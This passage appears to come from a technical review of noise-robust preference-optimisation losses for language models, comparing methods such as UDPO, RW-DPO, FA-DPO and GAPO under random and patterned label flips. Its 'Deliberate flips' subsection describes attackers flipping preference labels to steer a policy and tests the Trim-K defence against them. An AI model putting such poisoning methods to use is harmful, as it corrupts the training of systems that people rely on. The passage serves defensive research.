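In the averages above, UDPO led DPO by 9.6 points with no added flips and by 17.1 points with 40% of labels flipped, so more than half of the final lead was present without added flips. Dr. DPO also led by 13 points on the safety data with no added flips. A method that only corrected flips would have no advantage on correct labels, so these results suggest that both methods also help in some other way.

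One explanation is that the datasets already contain wrong labels. CompassDPO provides some support for this. It mixes in the reversed-label loss only for pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. In a run on Llama-3.2-3B without added flips, there were 1,469 such pairs, about 5% of the data. A separate reward model not used in training scored the rejected response higher in 1,328 of them. PLC-DPO's results on other datasets also support this explanation. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean, PLC-DPO only matched DPO until they added flips.

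Errors already in the labels seem too few to explain all of UDPO's 9.6-point gain. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, adding 20% flips lowered DPO's score by about 7 points. Audits suggest that 11% to 16% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, so undoing all the harm from those errors should add less than 7 points. This estimate is rough, because TL;DR may have a different error rate and natural errors may do more harm than random ones.

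IPO's result supports the same point. IPO uses a squared loss that keeps each pair near a target and does not model flips, yet it beat DPO by almost 5 points when no flips were added.

These results suggest that robust losses also act as general regularisers, which stop a policy from fitting its training pairs too closely. If so, limiting the margins can't be enough, because label smoothing and IPO both limit them directly and only IPO clearly beat DPO. The policies in the RW-DPO tests also seem to have needed more training rather than less, since a second pass raised DPO's score on the original labels from 37.8% to 50.0%.

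Some robust losses may instead win because they move the policy further from the reference model. rDPO enlarges margins and cDPO shrinks them, and in the RW-DPO tests rDPO did better than DPO while cDPO did worse. RW-DPO discounts contradicted labels, which also lets the remaining margins grow. UDPO may benefit in the same way, because Wang, Liu and colleagues searched only assumed flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%. These are well above the audited error rate of HH-RLHF, and overestimating the flip rate exaggerates margins. IPO doesn't fit this pattern, so moving further can't explain all the results. All four papers used the same β for every loss within a test. Tuning β separately for each loss, including DPO, would show how much of the lead remains when each policy can move as far as works best.

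### Where the corrections land

Because researchers know which labels they flipped, they can check whether a method's corrections fall on those labels. Luo and colleagues did this for the two best methods in their comparison. For each pair, they measured how much weight the method moved from the recorded label to the reversed one:

| Flip rate | PLC-DPO: average correction | PLC-DPO: share on flips | RW-DPO: average correction | RW-DPO: share on flips |
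|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10% | 3% | 26% |
| 20% | 12% | 20% | 4% | 43% |
| 30% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 51% |

PLC-DPO corrected flipped and correct labels equally, while RW-DPO corrected a flipped label two to three times as much as a correct one. But their average win rates on flipped data were almost the same, at 54.0% and 54.1% respectively. This suggests that finding the flipped labels was not what determined how well the two methods performed.

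The figures for PLC-DPO come from the final policy and may understate how well it found flips during training. Cho and colleagues reported more favourable measurements. Even if its corrections miss the flips, PLC-DPO can't be just a form of label smoothing, because cDPO, which spreads its correction evenly by design, had an average win rate 17 points lower.

RW-DPO's corrections target flipped labels more accurately, but they look too small to explain its results. With 30% of labels flipped, it discounted about 30% of the flipped labels and 13% of the correct ones. Among the labels that kept their full weight, the share of flips fell only from 30% to 26%. Between 20% and 30% flips, DPO's win rate changed by about 0.7 points for each percentage point of flips, so that four-point reduction should be worth around 3 points. RW-DPO beat DPO by 20.6 points. The discounted flips were the ones the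 policy contradicted most, and these have the largest gradients under DPO, so counting labels understates the effect of discounting them. Even so, other causes could account for much of the gap between 3 and 20.6 points.

The simulations in the same paper show what robust losses do when nothing but flips is wrong. The reward there is linear, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and every method's settings come from a validation set with correct labels. The error is the distance between the learned and true weights, relative to the size of the true weights:

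| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Corrected likelihood | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| RW-DPO | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Without flips, DPO was more accurate than every robust loss. The gains that robust losses bring to language models without added flips must therefore come from something missing in the simulation, either existing label errors or some feature of how large networks train. With flips, all four robust losses in the table cut the error substantially, and by similar amounts. Almost all of the improvement came from restoring the size of the weights. Their direction stayed about 22 degrees off on average, as with DPO. Label smoothing, which is not in the table, raised the error from 0.56 to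 0.61 at 20% flips.

Reward models offer a cleaner test on real text, because larger margins alone can't raise a best-of-20 win rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained reward models with the plain loss, the debiased loss and the corrected likelihood (URM), on the same data as their DPO policies. Averaged over the two models and two datasets, the gains over the plain loss were:

| | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
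|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased loss, DPO policy | +7.5 | +9.9 | +15.4 |
| Corrected likelihood, DPO policy | +9.6 | +15.3 | +17.1 |
| Debiased loss, reward model | −1.1 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Corrected likelihood, reward model | +2.3 | +4.4 | +8.5 |

For reward models, most of the gain appears only once labels are flipped, as expected if the losses are handling flips. The gain is also much smaller than for DPO policies, which suggests that much of the DPO gain depends on how far the policy moves rather than how well it ranks answers. In full reinforcement learning using the reward models' scores, with Qwen on HH, URM led the plain reward model by 5.3, 4.7 and 8.0 points at the three flip rates.

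With unlimited data, neither corrected loss would change the order of responses within compared pairs. URM's better rankings therefore probably come from the small weight it gives to labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, which makes the model less likely to memorise flipped labels over three passes through the data. The debiased loss gives those labels more weight than the plain loss does, and its rankings improved much less.

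## Which losses hold up when flips follow a pattern?

Patterned flips reduce the accuracy of most of the robust losses far more than random flips do, and some end up worse than plain DPO. FA-DPO, which estimates a flip probability for each pair, loses very little accuracy in its developers' tests, but those tests use flips that suit it unusually well.

### FA-DPO's tests

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback only. They created the flips in three steps:

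1. Set up a logistic model with random weights. It takes features of a pair, such as the lengths of its two responses, and outputs a number between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust the weights until the desired share of training pairs, from 10% to 40%, scores 0.8 or higher.
3. Flip every pair that scores 0.8 or higher, and leave the rest alone.

A pair's label never flips at a score of 0.79 and always flips at 0.80. The true flip probability is therefore either 0 or 1, and every label in the affected region is wrong.

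Xu and colleagues gave FA-DPO's model for estimating flips only the length features, so that it would not match the process that creates the flips. The mismatch may be small, because the other features either overlap with length or are zero before training starts.

The baselines for FA-DPO were DPO, SimPO, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO. They did not include the corrected likelihood with a single flip rate, which is FA-DPO's loss with the same $\varepsilon_x$ for every pair. Including it would have shown how much FA-DPO gains from letting the flip probability vary from pair to pair.

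| Preference accuracy, Pythia-1B | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UltraFeedback** | | | | | |
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Best other baseline | 70.8 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| *DPO if it learned every flip* | | *64.6* | *60.9* | *57.3* | *53.6* |
| **HH_Golden** | | | | | |
| DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
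| Best other baseline | 99.2 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| *DPO if it learned every flip* | | *89.1* | *79.3* | *69.6* | *59.8* |

*Percent of unmodified test pairs. The rows in italics are calculated, as explained below.*

The larger models gave similar results. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's accuracy was 78.9% on Llama and 78.5% on Mistral. The best baseline, ROPO, reached 66.6% and 64.4%.

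### Why the other losses fell so far

The baselines' accuracy is close to what one would expect from a policy that had learned the flips as if they were real preferences. Suppose a policy would rank a share $A$ of test pairs correctly after training on clean labels. If it instead learns the reversed preference throughout the affected region, and that region covers a share $\varepsilon$ of the test pairs, its accuracy falls to

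$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon(1-A)$$

The italic rows in the table use DPO's accuracy without added flips as $A$. DPO's measured accuracy is within about 3 points of these predictions on UltraFeedback and about 4 on HH_Golden. Llama seems to have learned only some of the flips. If it could have reached 79% with clean labels, learning every flip at a 40% flip rate would have left it at 56%, but it scored 65.0% with DPO.

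Random flips do much less harm to accuracy. In the UltraFeedback runs by Luo and colleagues, 30% random flips lowered DPO's accuracy from 66.7% to 65.3%, though on a different model. Random flips leave correct labels in the majority among similar pairs. In the FA-DPO tests, the affected region has no correct labels, so the debiased loss has none to offset the wrong ones. ROPO can drop a flipped pair but can't reverse its label.

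FA-DPO can reverse it. During the warm-up, the policy learns a general preference, mostly from correct pairs, that contradicts the labels in the affected region. Those pairs also resemble one another in length, so the flip model can raise their flip probability above one half. Their labels then push the policy in the right direction. Xu and colleagues report that the learned probabilities clearly separated the flipped pairs from the others.

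FA-DPO depends on its warm-up. Without it, FA-DPO was at most 1.4 points more accurate than plain DPO on HH_Golden with 20% flips. Even with a warm-up, its win rate varied with the training schedule. It was 70.0% with 20 policy batches per cycle and 82.9% with 50.

Both datasets also make flips easier to find than they would be in ordinary data. In HH_Golden, the chosen and rejected responses come from distinct distributions, and every method ranks at least 96.8% of test pairs correctly when no flips are added. A label that contradicts a policy this accurate is almost certainly a flip. For the UltraFeedback runs with added flips, Xu and colleagues removed pairs whose quality scores differed by 0.5 or less, leaving 42,400 of 61,100 pairs. Flips are hardest to detect in close pairs like those removed.

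FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback is oddly higher at 30% flips than at 10%. The flip model may have missed most of the flips when they were rare. A policy with a clean accuracy of 71% would score 66.8% if it learned the flipped labels throughout a region covering 10% of pairs, which is close to the 67.2% FA-DPO scored at that flip rate. The difference could also be due to chance. The published accuracies are averages over five random draws of 1,000 test pairs, which doesn't account for differences between training runs or between randomly generated flip patterns.

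### Accuracy and win rate disagree

The win rates, measured against the model before preference training, support FA-DPO less consistently.

| Win rate, Pythia-1B | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UltraFeedback** | | | | | |
| DPO | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| cDPO | 66.7 | 67.8 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| rDPO | 65.6 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| ROPO | 66.8 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 67.3 |
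| FA-DPO | 66.9 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| **HH_Golden** | | | | | |
| DPO | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| cDPO | 88.4 | 57.0 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 49.1 |
| rDPO | 77.3 | 82.8 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| ROPO | 70.5 | 81.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| FA-DPO | 88.7 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 78.6 |

When the share of flipped labels in UltraFeedback rose from 20% to 40%, DPO's win rate rose by 8 points while its accuracy fell by almost 7. At 40%, it barely separated preferred responses from rejected ones, yet the judge, DeepSeek-V3, still chose its answers over the starting model's 64% of the time. The policy could therefore produce answers the judge favored without reliably separating the responses people prefer from those they reject. FA-DPO beat the best baseline by 17 points in accuracy but by only 2.6 points in win rate. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

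The mismatch is reversed on HH_Golden, where DPO with 10% flips still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly but won only 34% of comparisons. Neither metric can replace the other, because accuracy depends on which of two given responses gets the higher reward and the win rate depends on what the policy writes. At 40% flips, FA-DPO also has large leads in win rate with the bigger models, 12.4 points for Llama and 14.0 for Mistral, with GPT-4o as the judge.

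On UltraFeedback, cDPO did best of the three older losses, followed by DPO and then rDPO. This reverses their order when Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random, where rDPO had higher win rates than DPO and cDPO had lower ones. The reversal makes sense if no correct labels offset the flips, because rDPO pushes the policy harder than DPO on every label, including the wrong ones, while cDPO limits how far any label can move it. On HH_Golden, though, both cDPO and rDPO beat DPO at every flip rate.

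### Flips that favour short responses

FA-DPO's features stay the same when two responses are swapped, so flips based on them don't systematically favour long or short answers. Cho and colleagues, who developed GAPO (not the PLC-DPO team), tested flips that do. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with labels flipped according to response length, which made shorter responses look better.

| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
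|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

*Preference accuracy in percent.*

Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every rate of random flips. When flips depended on length, it was less accurate than DPO at flip rates of 20% and above, and worse than guessing at those rates.

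A simple calculation suggests why the collapse came at 20%. Suppose the shorter response wins half the pairs before any flips, and every flip turns a win for the longer response into a win for the shorter one. The rule "shorter is better" then matches 60% of the labels after 10% flips and 70% after 20%. A model trained with Dr. DPO and no added flips ranked about 66% of pairs correctly. So from 20% onwards, length predicts the recorded labels better than what that model had learned about quality.

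Dr. DPO is especially vulnerable to such a pattern because it gives more weight to labels the policy already fits. Once the policy starts to prefer short responses, the remaining labels that favor better but longer responses lose weight. A policy that mostly picks the shorter response could plausibly have an accuracy of 44.9% if people chose the longer one slightly more often in the original data.

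GAPO weights pairs by how easily a small change to the model reduces their margins. Cho and colleagues describe it as the strongest method throughout, but it tied with DPO at a 40% flip rate. It led DPO by 3.5 points without added flips, 4.0 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%, so little of its advantage seems to come from handling the bias. DPO also scored lower at 10% than at 20% or 30%, another sign that differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

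### Flips tied to an irrelevant feature

The linear-reward simulations by Luo and colleagues show the same problem, measured as the angle between the learned and true weights. In one design, flips become more likely as a feature unrelated to the true preference increases. In another, 5% or 10% of labels flip, but only on clear-cut pairs, which have a true margin of at least 3.5.

| Method | Irrelevant feature, 10% flips | Irrelevant feature, 40% flips | Irrelevant feature, average | Clear-cut pairs |
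|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the correct labels | 9° | 9° | 9° | 4.5° |
| DPO | 16° | 58° | 34° | 8.6° |
| rDPO | 16° | 58° | 34° | 8.4° |
| Corrected likelihood | 14° | 58° | 33° | 5.3° |
| PLC-DPO | 15° | 59° | 33° | 6.4° |
| RW-DPO | 14° | 59° | 32° | 5.3° |

*Angle between the learned and true reward. The average covers flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with skewed features.*

When flips depended on the irrelevant feature, no method came close to restoring the direction of the weights. Luo and colleagues report average angular errors of 0.57 to 0.59 radians, compared with 0.15 for the correct labels. The robust losses brought the size of the weights closer to its true value, which lowered the overall error from 0.67 for DPO to between 0.53 and 0.56. This makes the margins more realistic but barely improves the rankings.

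The corrected likelihood and RW-DPO both removed most of the extra error caused by clear-cut flips. The corrected likelihood did so with one flip rate for the whole dataset and without flagging any labels, so a method doesn't have to identify flips to limit their harm. rDPO gained almost nothing, probably because it doesn't reduce the weight of labels that strongly contradict the model.

Luo and colleagues did not include FA-DPO in these simulations. Testing it would have been informative because a logistic flip model that includes the irrelevant feature could closely describe the first kind of flip. With real data, a developer would first have to guess which feature to include. FA-DPO's list covers length, log-probability and margin, but not features such as formatting or a confident tone.

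### Patterned errors in simulated robots

Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of flip patterns, but on simulated robots that learn from preferences between short movements. They mainly studied RIME, a method built for random flips. It keeps labels that are close to the reward model's predictions and reverses those that contradict them most strongly.

| Flips at a rate of 30% | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
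|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Where the reward model is least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Combination of both | 369 | 295 | 156 |

*Average final score of robots trained with RIME. Higher is better.*

Patterned flips did more harm than random ones in two of the three tasks. At a 10% flip rate, they led to a lower score in 83% of task-pattern combinations. Each score averages only five runs, and the standard deviations in the table range from 83 to 228 points, so few of the individual differences are conclusive. Some of the larger ones are hard to attribute to chance. In HalfCheetah with 40% flips, the average score was 309 under random flips and 2 when the flips fell on the pairs the reward model was least certain about.

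These results suggest that the harm from flips on close pairs depends on why the pairs are close. Two movements can be close because they look alike or because the current reward model scores them alike. Li and colleagues suggest that errors on movements that look alike do less harm because their true rewards are similar too. In Walker with 40% flips, the score was 360 with such errors and 120 with random flips. But a reward model may also be uncertain about two movements that differ greatly in quality. Flips on those pairs remove the correct labels that would improve it most, and RIME can't recognise the flips because the model makes no firm prediction that the flipped labels would contradict.

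Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that aren't designed to handle flips. RIME was the best of the four in only 6% of cases in HalfCheetah, 37% in Walker and 44% in Quadruped, which they take as a sign that it generalises poorly. But each of four methods would be best 25% of the time by chance, so RIME did better than chance in Walker and Quadruped and clearly worse only in HalfCheetah.

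### Deliberate flips

An attacker can choose the pattern of flips that does the most damage. Yang and colleagues tested their defence, Trim-K, on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. Their policy is log-linear and uses fixed features from a small text-embedding model, so it is far simpler than a language model. They measured the damage as the KL divergence from the policy DPO learns from the original labels, so a value of zero means the attack had no effect.

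One attack flipped the pairs whose responses differ most in their features. DPO reached a divergence of 0.155, Trim-K 0.018, and the softer version, which keeps those pairs at reduced weight, 0.064. This attack is the best possible case for Trim-K, which removes exactly the 48,000 pairs that the attacker flipped and so trains only on correct labels. Its remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from having less data.

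A second attack flipped labels chosen to push the policy towards a particular target. Yang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point to their own methods and to DPO. With the penalty, divergence was 0.130 for DPO, 0.118 for Trim-K (about 9% lower) and 0.123 for the soft version. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the versions with a penalty had a lower divergence than DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were flipped. At lower rates, discarding data and restraining the policy could do more harm than the attack.

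### How realistic are these patterns?

The flips in FA-DPO's tests don't look much like the mistakes of tired annotators. An annotator who is too tired to compare two long responses and picks one at random gets half of such pairs wrong. Flipping nearly all of them would require a consistent preference for the worse response, and FA-DPO's features describe the pair as a whole, not which response is better. A data-processing error that swapped the labels of all long pairs, or tampering, would resemble the tested flips more closely.

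The most striking result depends on this. If each pair's flip probability is below one half and the same in both directions, ordinary training on enough data preserves the order of the two responses in each pair. DPO's accuracy would then fall much less, and FA-DPO would have less room to improve on it. Xu and colleagues could have tested this by drawing the flips at random, with their logistic model's output as the probability, instead of flipping every pair that scored above 0.8.

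GAPO's length-dependent test is more realistic in form, since annotators do seem to have directional biases about length. But the test flips labels in favour of shorter responses, while studies of human preferences mostly find a bias towards longer ones. The simulated bias may also be far too strong, since it reverses 20% of all labels, which is more than the share of HH-RLHF labels judged wrong for any reason in audits.

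Human annotators are least consistent when two responses are close in quality, so flips on similar pairs best match what is known about them. Gao and colleagues found that, for language models, such flips did no more harm than uniform ones, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same. This more realistic pattern may therefore be one of the less harmful ones.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing natural errors. They had three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL judge pairs of images from two simulated tasks, and they could check each judgment against the simulator. For comparison, they flipped the same share of correct labels at random.

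| Task and model | Wrong labels | Score with the model's own errors | Score with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In CartPole, where the goal is to keep a pole upright, the smallest model's errors did far less damage than random flips. Most of those errors were on nearly identical images. In four of the other five rows, the model's errors did more harm than random flips, although each result for the larger models comes from a single run. No robot learned to play soccer under either kind of error, so those scores are little help in comparing the two. Models' errors in labeling images also may not resemble human errors in labeling text.

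FA-DPO's closest test on naturally occurring flips is the run on UltraFeedback without added flips, in which the flip model used all six features. FA-DPO's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than DPO's and 2.3 points higher than ROPO's, but its win rate was about the same as theirs. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge, and Xu and colleagues did not verify them, so the accuracy gain could come from correcting wrong labels or from a general benefit of the loss. To separate the two, researchers could train a model with each loss on the original labels of a dataset such as HH-RLHF, then test the models on pairs that people had verified as carefully as the gold labels in Skywork-Reward-V2.
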